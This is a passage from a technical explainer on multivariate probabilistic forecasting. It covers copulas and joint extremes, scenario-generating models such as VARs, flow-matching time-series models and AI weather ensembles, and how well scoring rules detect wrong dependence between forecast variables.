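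The details of the correlations mattered more between series. Replacing the estimated correlations with their average, or assigning them to the wrong series, worsened the between-series score on 12 of the 14 tasks. The copula also helped when the models had used all the related series to produce their marginals.

Vercellino (2026) ran a smaller test with the same logic using WIRED, a software package that mixes eight simple forecasting methods into a marginal for each series and joins the marginals with a copula. On artificial data, the copula improved the variogram score by 16% compared with drawing independently from the same marginals. On four European stock indices the improvement was 44%, though that test used only eight starting dates. When the artificial series were independent, the copula made almost no difference, so estimating dependence that wasn't there did little harm.

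However, a simpler method did best in both tests. It resampled past changes for each series and joined them with a fixed Gaussian copula. Its variogram score on the artificial data was 13% better than WIRED's, largely because its marginals were better.

These studies measure improvement over forecasts that assume independence, which are easy to beat when a series persists from one step to the next. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that better scores don't show that a copula has recovered the true dependence or that it leads to better decisions.

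### Joint extremes

A Gaussian copula can match the dependence in ordinary weeks and still fail in extreme ones, when users need the answer most. Suppose the normal scores of two regions, north and south, have a correlation of 0.5. If the north is above its 90% quantile, the chance that the south is above its own is 32%. That chance drops to 13% at the 99% quantile and 5% at the 99.9% quantile. For any correlation below 1, it keeps falling towards zero as the quantile rises, a property called tail independence.

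Other copulas keep extremes linked. The Student-t copula divides all the normal values in a scenario by one shared random number, so when that number is small, every variable tends to be extreme at once. Lowering its degrees-of-freedom parameter strengthens the link between extremes. The Clayton copula links low values strongly and high values weakly. The table compares the three copulas at the same overall rank correlation (a Kendall's tau of one third).

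| How extreme | Gaussian | Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | Clayton, low values | Clayton, high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most extreme 10% | 32% | 38% | 53% | 18% |
| Most extreme 1% | 13% | 29% | 50% | 2% |
| Most extreme 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Limit | 0 | 25% | 50% | 0 |

Each figure is the chance that one variable is this extreme given that the other is. Both regions would exceed their 99% quantiles on about one day in 775 with the Gaussian copula and about one day in 350 with the Student-t copula.

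Choosing between the two copulas from data is hard. In ten years of daily records, the Gaussian copula predicts about five such days and the Student-t copula about ten, so an unusual decade could favor the wrong copula. Vercellino found that replacing the Student-t copula with a Gaussian one worsened the variogram score by only about 1% on the artificial data and left the energy score unchanged. These scores are averages over mostly ordinary outcomes, so they reveal little about how well a copula predicts extremes.

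The Student-t copula uses a single parameter, the degrees of freedom, for the extremes of all pairs, and it treats highs and lows alike. With 4 degrees of freedom, it links extremes even between uncorrelated variables: the chance that one is extreme given that the other is approaches about 8% at the far end of the distribution. Vine copulas are more flexible because they build the joint distribution from pairs, each of which can have its own type of copula. For three variables, a vine might use one copula for A and B, another for B and C, and a third for A and C given B. A vine can therefore link the low output of two wind farms with a Clayton copula and use Gaussian copulas elsewhere. To keep large vines manageable, forecasters often assume that most of the conditional pairs are independent. They also usually assume that the copula for A and C given B is the same whatever the value of B,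 which may be false.

*Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* (Huk, Wang and Bresar, May 2026) replaced the fixed formulas with a neural network. The method first fits a separate marginal model to each series and converts the past outcomes to normal scores. It then gradually adds noise, which destroys the dependence but leaves every marginal normal. The network learns to recognise how much noise a sample contains. Comparing its probabilities for "no noise" and "all noise" shows how much more likely a combination of values is than under independence, which is what a copula describes. To draw scenarios, the method starts from independent noise, restores the dependence step by step, and uses the marginal models to convert the scores back to the original units.

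Huk and colleagues tested the copula method on ten-minute returns of nine cryptocurrencies in 2022, forecasting one step ahead. When more than two currencies had extreme returns at once, its CRPS was 11% and 13% lower than those of two diffusion models that learn marginals and dependence together. The diffusion models gave almost no probability to four or more simultaneous extremes, while the copula method gave them a noticeable probability. Over all times, the copula method's CRPS was 7% worse than that of the better diffusion model.

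This is promising, but it doesn't show that the diffusion copula was the reason. The method also had different marginals, with heavy tails that suit cryptocurrency returns, and CRPS evaluates marginals. Huk and colleagues didn't compare the diffusion copula with a Gaussian, Student-t or vine copula on the same marginals, which would have isolated the effect of the dependence. They also didn't test it over several steps, where the persistence of extremes matters too.

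### How uncertain the event probability is

Counting scenarios gives a single probability for an event, but that probability depends on estimated marginals and estimated dependence. In *Vine Copula VAR* (October 2026), Ng and Tao derive an interval for the probability that allows for estimation error in both. They forecast with a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each variable from recent values of all of them, and use a vine copula to describe how the forecast errors go together. They fit the copula to past errors, expressed as the percentile of each outcome within the forecast issued just before it.

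In simulations with 250 to 4,000 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true probability 94.1% to 95.5% of the time. Ng and Tao then left out one source of uncertainty at a time. When they ignored the uncertainty in the current marginals, coverage for the event that three variables all fall at least one standard deviation below average dropped from 94.9% to 50.6% with Gaussian dependence, and from 94.1% to 35.8% with Clayton dependence. Most of the uncertainty for this kind of event came from the marginals.

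The type of copula still mattered. When the true dependence was Clayton, a Gaussian copula fitted to 4,000 observations gave probabilities that were typically wrong by 1.16 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for a Clayton copula. The Gaussian copula's intervals contained the true probability only about 12% of the time. The intervals also depend on the shape of the marginals. When the errors had heavier tails than the normal distribution the method assumes, coverage fell to 59% with 1,000 observations and to 33% with 4,000. Coverage was lower with more data because the intervals narrowed around a wrong estimate.

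Ng and Tao also used the method to forecast the probability that US employment and industrial production would both fall in the coming month. They used 14 economic variables and only the data available at each date. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if both fell, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

| Dependence between the errors | October 2005 to December 2019 | 2020 to 2024 |
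|---|---|---|
| Estimated with a Gaussian vine | 0.0446 | 0.1146 |
| None | 0.0408 | 0.1019 |

Leaving the dependence out gave better forecasts in both periods. The VAR already predicts employment and production from the same recent data, so both forecasts fall together when the economy weakens, and the copula adds only the dependence between their forecast errors. The difference is small, and joint falls are uncommon in the 171 months before 2020 and the 60 after, so this is weak evidence against the estimated dependence. But it shows that adding dependence doesn't always make the forecast probability of an event more accurate, even when the event involves two clearly related variables.

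The intervals were also wide, averaging 14.5 percentage points before 2020 and typically running from almost 0 to almost 100% in 2020 to 2024. A planner given only the central probability would not have known how little the data could narrow it down.

### When past dependence stops holding

All these methods assume that quantities will keep varying together as they did in the data used to estimate the dependence. Choi and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their approach, and Huk and colleagues build it into theirs by assuming that current conditions affect the marginals but not the copula. The standard counterexample is financial markets, where assets that move fairly independently in normal times tend to fall together in a crash.

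In the electricity example, suppose the correlation between regions is 0.9 in heatwaves and 0.2 in mild weeks, with errors persisting as before. The probability that the total passes 14 is then 10% in a heatwave and 5.3% in a mild week. A utility that assumes a correlation of 0.5 every week would report 7.5% in both cases. That figure is about right on average, but the utility would buy too little fuel before a heatwave.

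When estimating correlations, forecasters can give more weight to recent data or to data from similar conditions. WIRED estimates one set of correlations from calm periods and another from turbulent ones, and blends them according to how turbulent the series have been lately. In Vercellino's tests this made little difference. The variogram score was 0.6% better than with fixed correlations on the artificial data, which included a series whose correlations suddenly rose, and 5% worse on the stock indices. Both kinds of weighting leave less data for estimating the correlations. Ten years of daily records may contain only a few heatwaves, and the utility would have to use those few to estimate how the two regions behave when both are under strain.

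## The case for models that generate whole futures

A utility whose two regions have a correlation of 0.9 in heatwaves and 0.2 in mild weeks needs a forecast whose dependence changes with the weather. Some forecasters therefore train one model to learn the marginals and the dependence together. The model turns the recent history into a scenario with a value for every variable at every step. Its scenarios can have the two regions moving together when the history shows a heatwave building, and more independently in a mild week.

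A pretrained model of this kind can also use patterns it learned from other series. *PathFM* points out that a copula fitted to a series' own history needs that history to be long and representative, while a model already trained on millions of series does not. If a shop opened two months ago, a copula for its sales has only two months of data to learn from.

### One step at a time

The simplest generator is a vector autoregression, the VAR that Ng and Tao combined with a vine copula. Let N and S be northern and southern demand, measured as the difference from normal for the time of year, and suppose that hot weather usually reaches the north a day before the south. A VAR for the two regions might be

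N today = 0.8 × N yesterday + a

S today = 0.3 × N yesterday + 0.5 × S yesterday + b

where a and b are random shocks. Each shock is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.5.

Suppose N is 1.0 today and S is 0.4. To get correlated shocks, the computer draws two independent normal values and mixes them, as in the Gaussian copula. If the values are 0.90 and −0.30, then a is 0.90 and b is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.866 × (−0.30) = 0.19. Tomorrow's demands in this scenario are

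N = 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.90 = 1.70

S = 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.19 = 0.69.

For the day after, the computer puts these drawn values into the same equations as "yesterday" and draws new shocks. If the shocks are −0.40 and 0.75, the demands are

N = 0.8 × 1.70 − 0.40 = 0.96

S = 0.3 × 1.70 + 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.75 = 1.61.

Five more rounds complete the week, and starting again from today with new shocks gives another scenario. Fair's simulated economy worked the same way, with random shocks in 30 equations.

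Each draw affects everything after it. If the first normal value had been −0.90 instead of 0.90 and the others had stayed the same, southern demand on the second day would have been 0.62 instead of 1.61. The equations also capture the lag between the regions. The correlation between tomorrow's northern error and the next day's southern error is 0.45, but the correlation between tomorrow's southern error and the next day's northern error is 0.31. The shortcut of multiplying two sets of correlations cannot represent this lag.

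This procedure gives draws from the joint distribution because of the chain rule of probability. Writing y₁ for all the values at step 1, y₂ for all the values at step 2 and so on,

p(y₁, y₂, …, y_T | history) = p(y₁ | history) × p(y₂ | history, y₁) × … × p(y_T | history, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

The rule holds for any distribution. If the computer draws y₁ from the first factor, puts it into the second factor to draw y₂, and so on, each complete sequence occurs with the probability on the left. The variables at each step must be drawn together, which is why the shocks are correlated. The computer must also feed back the values it drew, not the average forecasts. If it fed back tomorrow's averages, 0.8 and 0.5, tomorrow's shock would not affect the following day's forecast, and the errors on different days would be independent.

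A VAR uses the same coefficients and the same shock correlation every week, so it cannot represent a dependence that strengthens in heatwaves. Neural networks can, because they compute a new distribution for the next step from the current state. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN. Both predict the next state of the global atmosphere from the last two states, then feed the prediction back in.

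### Why long simulations go wrong

As with the original Chronos, each step of a GenCast path depends on the one before, so the steps must be computed in order. A 15-day forecast takes 30 steps, each covering 12 hours. Because GenCast is a diffusion model, each step takes many passes through the network to turn noise into a weather map.

Small errors also grow, as they did in some of the step-by-step paths that Baron and colleagues drew. Suppose the coefficient for the north should be 0.8 but the fitted model has 0.9. A deviation of 1.0 today then leaves 0.9 tomorrow instead of 0.8, a minor difference, but after seven days it leaves 0.48 instead of 0.21. A coefficient above 1 is worse because the deviation itself grows. At 1.05, it reaches about 19 times its original size after 60 steps.

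Neural networks can fail in a similar way, because a slightly unrealistic state is unlike the training data, so the next prediction may be even less realistic. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) ran AIFS-CRPS, an ensemble model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), far beyond its normal forecast range. By the benchmark's criterion, forecasts of near-surface temperature became unstable after 26 days on average and those of sea-level pressure after only two days, while high-altitude wind lasted more than two years. All nine variables tested lost their seasonal cycle within 35 to 158 days.

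One remedy is to train the model on its own multi-step simulations, so that it learns to correct its own errors. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) tested this on a small weather ensemble. Without this training stage, the average CRPS was 2.8% worse. In the tropics, the 15-day error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, was 146% higher.

Another remedy is to learn several steps together. Wyrod, Chattopadhyay and Venturi (2025), in *Generative forecasting with joint probability models*, trained networks to generate short segments of consecutive states. To forecast, they drew many segments, picked the one whose earlier states best matched the recent history, and used its last state as the next value. On two standard chaotic systems, the Lorenz-63 and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations, this gave better short-term forecasts than models that learn only the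 next step, and its long simulations matched the systems' statistics much more closely.

### Turning noise into a future

*PathFM* uses a method called flow matching to generate a whole block of future values for all variables at once. A neural network gradually transforms a block of random noise into a realistic future.

For each training example, the computer takes an actual future Y from past data and a block of noise Z of the same shape. It picks a time t between 0, which is pure noise, and 1, which is the finished future, and finds the point that lies that far along the straight line between them:

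X = (1 − t) × Z + t × Y.

The velocity along this line is Y − Z. The network receives X, t and the history, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and Y − Z.

Many lines from different noise to different futures pass close to the same point, so the network learns their average velocity. Suppose demand always ends up either 1 above normal in both regions or 1 below normal in both, with equal probability, and the noise is (0.9, −0.2). If the actual future is (1, 1), the target velocity is (0.1, 1.2). If it is (−1, −1), the target is (−1.9, −0.8). At t = 0 the noise is unrelated to the outcome, so the best prediction is the average, (−0.9, 0.2), which points towards (0, 0), midway between the two futures. At later times, lines through points where the two numbers have a positive sum more often lead to (1, 1), so the average velocity there tilts towards (1, 1).

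To generate a scenario, the computer draws new noise, uses the network to compute the velocity v, moves a short distance and repeats the last two steps until t = 1. This solves the differential equation dX/dt = v(X, t, history). In the example, noise with a positive sum ends at (1, 1) and noise with a negative sum ends at (−1, −1). The two demands always match, even though the two noise values were independent, because the northern velocity depends on the current southern value. The velocity also depends on the history, so the dependence between the demands can change from week to week.

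*PathFM* uses a transformer that applies attention along each series through time and across series at the same time. Its developers trained versions with 126 million and 300 million parameters on 83 million real and synthetic series, with horizons of up to 480 steps. For longer forecasts, *PathFM* continues each path from its own generated values, so errors can still build up from one block to the next.

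Lim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?*, worked out that if a flow-matching model fitted its training data perfectly, its velocity at any point would be a weighted mixture of velocities from transitions in the data, so its forecasts would be pieced together from past transitions. A forecaster who wants the probability of a combination that has never happened therefore relies on how the network generalises, which the training target does not control.

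### From ten passes to one

*PathFM* originally needed ten passes through the network to turn noise into a future. Distillation, which means training a fast model to imitate a slow one, cut this to one or two. The method divides the path from noise to future into 20 intervals and trains the fast model, the student, to predict the velocity for every interval from the starting point alone. Each training step follows the student's predicted moves to some interval, uses the original model to compute the correct velocity there, and adjusts the student towards it. The trained student can then produce a future in a single pass by adding up all 20 moves. On the marginal score of fev-bench, where higher is better, the student scored 0.447 with one pass and the original model scored 0.440 with ten.

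A single pass also makes it practical to train on the finished forecasts. In the last training stage, *PathFM* generates eight futures for a history whose outcome is known, and is trained to improve their CRPS for each variable and step. With so few samples, ordinary CRPS favours forecasts that are too narrow, so the developers used fair CRPS, a version that removes this bias. This CRPS doesn't measure dependence between variables or steps, so they kept the original model's velocities as a second training target. The extra stage raised the fev-bench score only from 0.447 to 0.449. When they also trained on the CRPS of each path's average and maximum, the score for whole paths got slightly worse.

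The table shows the time each model takes to produce 288-step paths from 2,048 past steps on an Nvidia L4, a mid-range graphics processor. The quantile models' times include drawing independent values from their quantiles, which is the least compute-intensive way to make paths.

| Model | Time for one history | Time for 16 histories |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (quantiles) | 22.5 ms | 73 ms |
| TiRex-2 (quantiles) | 27.6 ms | 51 ms |
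| *PathFM*, 126 million parameters, one pass | 51.6 ms | 215 ms |
| Sundial (generates paths) | 69.6 ms | 1,085 ms |
| TimesFM-3 (quantiles) | 160.6 ms | 515 ms |

*PathFM* generates 32 paths in about 52 milliseconds, more than twice as long as Chronos-2 takes but a third of the time TimesFM-3, a much larger model, takes. The 300-million-parameter version takes about twice as long as the smaller one. A forecaster who needs thousands of paths for a rare event would need more computing time to generate them.

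### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, two futures that start almost identically soon diverge. Nobody can predict the exact path for long, but a good simulation should keep behaving like the real system. The Lorenz equations, for example, describe a path that circles two lobes, switching between them irregularly.

*PathFM* compares a separate version of its model, trained on simulated chaotic systems, with a fine-tuned Chronos-2 and with PANDA, a model pretrained on chaotic dynamics. Each model continued 135 systems for 4,096 steps. The table shows how far the generated values were from the system's usual range of states, and how much their mix of fast and slow oscillations differed from the system's. Lower is better in every column.

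| Model | Error over 64 steps | Error over 512 steps | Distance from usual states | Error in oscillations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chronos, fine-tuned | 24.80 | 47.24 | 0.411 | 0.148 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 21.07 | 40.07 | 9.686 | 0.269 |
| PANDA | 19.09 | 41.22 | 0.588 | 0.195 |
| *PathFM*, ten passes | 16.45 | 34.50 | 0.251 | 0.061 |
| *PathFM*, two passes | 16.69 | 34.97 | 0.316 | 0.066 |
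| Real continuations | – | – | 0.047 | 0.014 |

*PathFM* was best on every measure. In the Lorenz example, the forecasts from Chronos-2 and PANDA shrank to the centre within 256 steps. Both models continued a single central forecast, which lies between the lobes once it is unclear which lobe the path will be on. Feeding that forecast back in keeps it there.

The long simulations therefore compare sampled paths with repeated point forecasts, which gives *PathFM* an advantage unrelated to flow matching. The original Chronos is a fairer comparison because it also samples. It stayed closer to the usual states than PANDA did, although its errors over 64 and 512 steps were the largest in the table. Even the two-pass version of *PathFM* had 23% to 60% lower long-run errors than the original Chronos, so sampling alone doesn't explain *PathFM*'s advantage. *PathFM* also beat the other models on the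 30 systems absent from its training data, but its distance from the usual states was still about five times that of real continuations. These tests measure a system's typical behaviour, so they don't show whether the probability of a particular event is right in a particular situation.

### A weather model trained only on marginals

GenCast's training target is the whole next state of the atmosphere, so it has to learn how places and variables vary together. FGN, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is instead trained only on fair CRPS, calculated separately for each variable at each location and averaged.

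Marginal scores alone should not be enough to judge models that generate whole futures. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), the paper on a rival ensemble, notes that shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble separately at each point would leave the CRPS, a marginal score, unchanged but make the maps physically impossible.

FGN nevertheless produces largely realistic weather maps. At each six-hour step, a scenario gets its randomness from a single vector of 32 random numbers. The vector adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, in the same way everywhere on the globe. The output has 84 fields (six variables at 13 heights plus six at the surface) on a grid of about a million points, so 32 random numbers drive 87 million values. To allow for uncertainty about the model itself, the developers trained four networks separately and drew a quarter of the scenarios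 from each.

Alet and colleagues compared 56-member ensembles from FGN and GenCast on 2023 weather. To test dependence between places, they scored forecasts of the average and the maximum over regions 120 to 3,828 kilometres across. To test dependence between variables, they scored forecasts of wind speed, which combines the east–west and north–south winds, and of the difference in height between two pressure surfaces.

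| Forecast quantity | FGN's average improvement in CRPS over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Each variable at each location | 6.5% |
| Average over a region | 8.7% |
| Maximum over a region | 7.5% |
| Wind speed near the surface | 4.8% |
| Height difference between the 300 and 500 hPa surfaces | 7.8% |

These scores also improve when the marginals get better. FGN's marginals were 6.5% better, so gains of 5% to 9% don't show that its dependence is better than GenCast's. They do suggest its dependence is not much worse, because a forecast with badly wrong correlations would lose its advantage on regional averages. FGN's forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks, which depend on many places and variables, also had about a one-day accuracy advantage over GenCast's at lead times of 3 to 5.5 days.

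FGN is also larger than GenCast, but size doesn't explain all of its success. A version with a single network of GenCast's size, the same time step and no training on multi-step simulations still beat GenCast on more than 90% of marginal targets and generally did better on the joint ones.

Alet and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. With only 32 random numbers, the network can't give every location its own randomness. It also applies the same weights at every location, so each random number changes the weather across the globe in a coordinated way. They speculate that the easiest way to get all the marginals right under these constraints is to model how the forecast values depend on each other, but they say this doesn't guarantee a good joint distribution.

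A network limited to a single random number U can't make the temperatures of two towns independent, but the limit doesn't determine how they depend on each other. The network could put both at percentile U, or one at U and the other at 1 − U, and get the same CRPS either way. The right choice has to come from the structure of the network, which treats towns with similar weather similarly.

Some of FGN's maps, especially those of humidity at high altitude, also showed honeycomb patterns that match the mesh inside the network. Alet and colleagues suggest that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few and force false correlations between neighbouring points. One of the networks they trained produced unstable simulations, so they discarded it and trained a replacement.

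### Later weather ensembles

Google based its WeatherNext 2 forecasts on FGN. In September 2026 it replaced them with forecasts from a larger model, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026). The new model gives hourly forecasts for surface variables on a finer grid, and its upper-air forecasts are roughly 5% better than its predecessor's. In a test from July 1 to August 11, 2026, they were about 10% better in the first week than those of the second version of AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble. For rainfall averaged over regions, WeatherNext 3's advantage over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did not shrink systematically as the regions grew.

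The flaws in individual scenarios remained. Rasp and colleagues write that training on marginals lets the model "cheat" on the dependence to improve its score at each point. Hexagonal patterns appear in most variables and are worst in rainfall and in temperature forecasts for weather stations. The station forecasts also jump every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers. Between jumps, a scenario tends to be warmer or colder than the ensemble average across the whole globe.

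Rasp and colleagues consider the forecasts highly usable because the quantiles are mostly free of these flaws and many applications need only quantiles. But the flaws matter for estimating the probability of events. A shared warm offset makes distant cities hot at the same time too often, so the scenarios would overstate the probability of high demand across a continent. The jumps would also distort the probability of a sudden change from one hour to the next. A model with a better CRPS could therefore give worse estimates of these probabilities.

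Other groups have changed the training to control dependence more directly. ECMWF's *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) found that scoring AIFS-CRPS only point by point gave its maps too much small-scale variation. Scoring them at several spatial scales brought them closer to the observed weather. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) also applies CRPS to the strength of each wavelength in the maps, because an ensemble can be accurate at every point and still be inconsistent as a whole.

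Training on CRPS alone can also make an ensemble too narrow. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that FGN and FourCastNet 3 both improved at first, then got worse on new data as their spread shrank. Also training the networks to recover weather maps from noisy versions lowered CRPS by 10% for FGN and 8% for FourCastNet 3. Combining a diffusion-style task with a marginal score, as *PathFM* does for time series, may therefore work better than the score alone.

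### Cost and marginal accuracy

Generators have usually needed more computing than quantile models. Training GenCast took 160 days on a single specialised chip, according to Cheon, and FGN took 490. AIFS-CRPS took 896 days on Nvidia H100 processors. These chips differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

The computing these models need has fallen quickly. Cheon's ensemble, Sonny-ENS, needed 2.7 days of training on one older Nvidia A40 and produces 51 scenarios of 15 days in 69 seconds. It varies its scenarios by randomly switching off parts of three small networks. On weather from 2022, it had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 targets, although FGN's CRPS was 6.3% lower than Sonny-ENS's. FGN needs one network pass per step and produces a forecast eight times faster than GenCast, even though it takes twice as many steps.

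For time series, the more serious objection was accuracy. Sundial, a pretrained flow model from 2025, generates paths for each series separately, and its marginals are clearly worse than those of quantile models. It scored 0.334 on fev-bench's marginal metric, where higher is better, while Chronos-2 scored 0.473. Sundial's paths could be used to forecast weekly totals, but its forecasts for individual time steps were much less accurate than a quantile model's.

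*PathFM* has largely removed this objection. Its larger version scored 0.474 on fev-bench, about the same as Chronos-2 and behind TimesFM-3 at 0.490. Its intervals are still slightly too narrow. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) surveyed probabilistic forecasting in *Beyond Point Forecasts* and ran their own comparison of methods. They found that no approach was best in every setting, and that the most accurate, best calibrated and fastest models can all be different.

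### Dependence that nobody can read off

A Gaussian copula for the utility's fourteen quantities has 91 correlations, and an analyst can check each one. A generator has millions of parameters, none of which is the correlation between north and south. The analyst can calculate that correlation from a set of scenarios, but it may change from one forecast to the next, and its true value for the week being forecast is unknown.

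Howard and Barnes (2026) show in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* that a generator can get dependence wrong while its marginals look fine. They trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level at eight stations on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead, and drew 500 scenarios for each of 184 starting dates between 2022 and 2025. At every lead time, the model beat random draws from past years on CRPS but did worse than those draws on the variogram score between stations. The largest shortfall was between Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. The model seems to have made them move together more closely than they do.

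The network was small and trained on only 26 years of data. To see whether more data would help, Howard and Barnes repeated the test on Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere that can generate unlimited data. They varied the training data from the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years. Forecasts five days ahead improved on both scores, but the gap between the two never closed. At ten days, CRPS kept improving with more data, while the variogram score stayed close to that of random past draws. A simple linear regression showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to diffusion models.

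Howard and Barnes also simulated Lorenz-96 directly from slightly different starting points. For these simulations, the improvement in the variogram score was 91% as large as the improvement in CRPS, compared with 75% for the diffusion model. They conclude that the weakness is specific to models learned from data. But the direct simulation used the exact equations that generated the data, an advantage no real weather or demand model has. Their results are a good reason to check the dependence in a generator's samples, but give less reason to expect a physical model to do better in practice.

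Some checks don't require knowing the true distribution. Wyrod and colleagues' segments overlap, so their model produces two distributions for the same moment, and a growing distance between them is a sign that the forecast is becoming unreliable. Cheon used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal signals into simpler features, to find where Sonny-ENS creates its uncertainty. The randomness enters mainly in the tropics, but the differences between scenarios grow fastest in the mid-latitude storm tracks. The pattern of growth correlated at 0.91 with a standard physical measure of where small disturbances amplify, although nothing in the training specified it.

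This makes it more plausible that the ensemble's spread has the right causes, but it doesn't test whether the probability of any particular joint event is correct. A demand forecaster has no comparable theory of how errors in the north and south should grow. Besher and colleagues list uncertainty about changing dependence as an unsolved problem.

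## Whether scores can detect wrong dependence

The utility forecasts fourteen demands for next week, and a week later it has one set of actual demands. If it gave a 7.5% probability that the total would exceed 14 and the total did, the forecast may still have been right. One week also can't show whether the errors in the two regions have a correlation of 0.5 or 0. A forecaster can judge a joint forecast only by comparing many past forecasts with what happened, usually by scoring each one and averaging the scores.

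A scoring rule turns a forecast distribution F and an outcome y into a number S(F, y). In the versions used here, lower is better. Forecasters want the rule to be proper, a condition that Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) set out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*. If the outcomes Y really come from a distribution G, then for every forecast F

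average of S(G, Y) ≤ average of S(F, Y).

Forecasters therefore can't expect to improve their score by reporting something they don't believe. The rule is strictly proper if only G itself reaches the lowest average. Both properties concern the average over infinitely many outcomes, so a forecaster with 30 past weeks can't tell from them whether a wrong forecast will score visibly worse.

### Three formulas

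CRPS grades the forecast of one variable at one step:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over such draws. The first term rewards a forecast for putting its probability close to the outcome. The second rewards spread, so that a forecaster can't improve the score by making the forecast too narrow. For a joint forecast, forecasters usually average the CRPS over all variables and time steps.

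The energy score has the same form but measures the distance between whole futures:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The distance ‖X − y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all variables and steps. A forecaster with M scenarios estimates each average in the score by averaging over those scenarios. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) gives two versions of this estimate. The standard version includes the zero distance between each scenario and itself, which understates the spread. The fair version leaves those pairs out, as does the fair CRPS used to train FGN.

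The variogram score compares values in pairs:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)², summed over all pairs i < j.

The power p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2, and the weights wᵢⱼ can emphasise certain pairs, such as neighbouring days. A forecast scores well if its values typically lie as far apart as the actual values do. Adding the same amount to every forecast value does not change the differences, so the variogram score is proper but not strictly proper.

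Suppose demand in each region ends up either 1 unit above normal or 1 unit below, with equal probability. In one forecast the two regions always match, and in another they are independent. The table gives each forecast's scores for two possible outcomes, with p = 1 for the variogram score.

| Outcome | Forecast | Average CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions high | Matching | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
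| Both regions high | Independent | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |
| North high, south low | Matching | 0.50 | 1.29 | 4 |
| North high, south low | Independent | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |

If the regions match every week, the matching forecast averages 0.71 on the energy score and the independent one averages 0.85. If the regions are independent, the matching forecast averages 1.00 and the independent one still averages 0.85. The CRPS is 0.50 in every row because it is computed only from each region's marginal distribution.

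The same happens with the utility's fourteen errors. If all the marginals are correct, the average CRPS is 1/√π, or 0.564, whether the scenarios link the errors or draw them independently, so scoring more past weeks would not distinguish the two forecasts.

The other scores do separate them, but slowly. The last column illustrates this with the northern and southern errors on Monday, which have a true correlation of 0.5. It gives the number of weeks each score needs for an 80% chance of detecting that a forecast treating these errors as independent is worse than the correct one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The calculation assumes independent weeks and many scenarios.

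| Score | Correct forecast | Independent forecast | Difference | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0 | no number is enough |
| Energy score | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.9% | roughly 100 |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 0.363 | 0.473 | 30% | about 80 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.694 | 2.838 | 5% | about 75 |

The likelihood is the probability density that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. It is the best possible way to tell two known distributions apart, but computing it requires a formula for the density, which a Gaussian copula has and many models that generate scenarios lack.

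### Nineteen errors and thirty forecasts

Real forecasts have many more than two quantities. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) used a power analysis to estimate how often scores detect errors in forecasts of 16 to 4,096 quantities. They simulated outcomes from a known distribution and scored both that distribution and a forecast with one deliberate error. They then estimated how often the average gap between the two scores over 30 outcomes would exceed a threshold that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time. Thirty is a realistic number of past forecasts for a time-series evaluation.

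They tried 19 errors: eleven in the marginals, six in the correlations, and two in the number of clusters. They sized each error so that the likelihood detected it 80% of the time. The table shows some of the detection rates, averaged over problem sizes, with the best number of scenarios for each score. A rate of 5% is no better than chance.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
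|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every average slightly wrong | 77% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| All correlations missing | 8% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Correlations missing within separate pairs | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| Correlations where none exist | 8% | 18% | 11% | 29% |
| Two clusters forecast as one | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the mean and covariance of the scenarios, and is almost the same as the likelihood of a normal distribution. It did best on correlations partly because the simulated data were normal. It failed on the clusters because the wrong forecast had the right mean and covariance. It also requires more scenarios than forecast quantities.

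According to Marcotte and colleagues, the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of past forecasts to detect missing correlations as well as the likelihood does. Published comparisons have used far fewer. For example, a popular electricity dataset has 5,790 time points, but researchers typically test on only seven forecasts of 8,880 quantities each.

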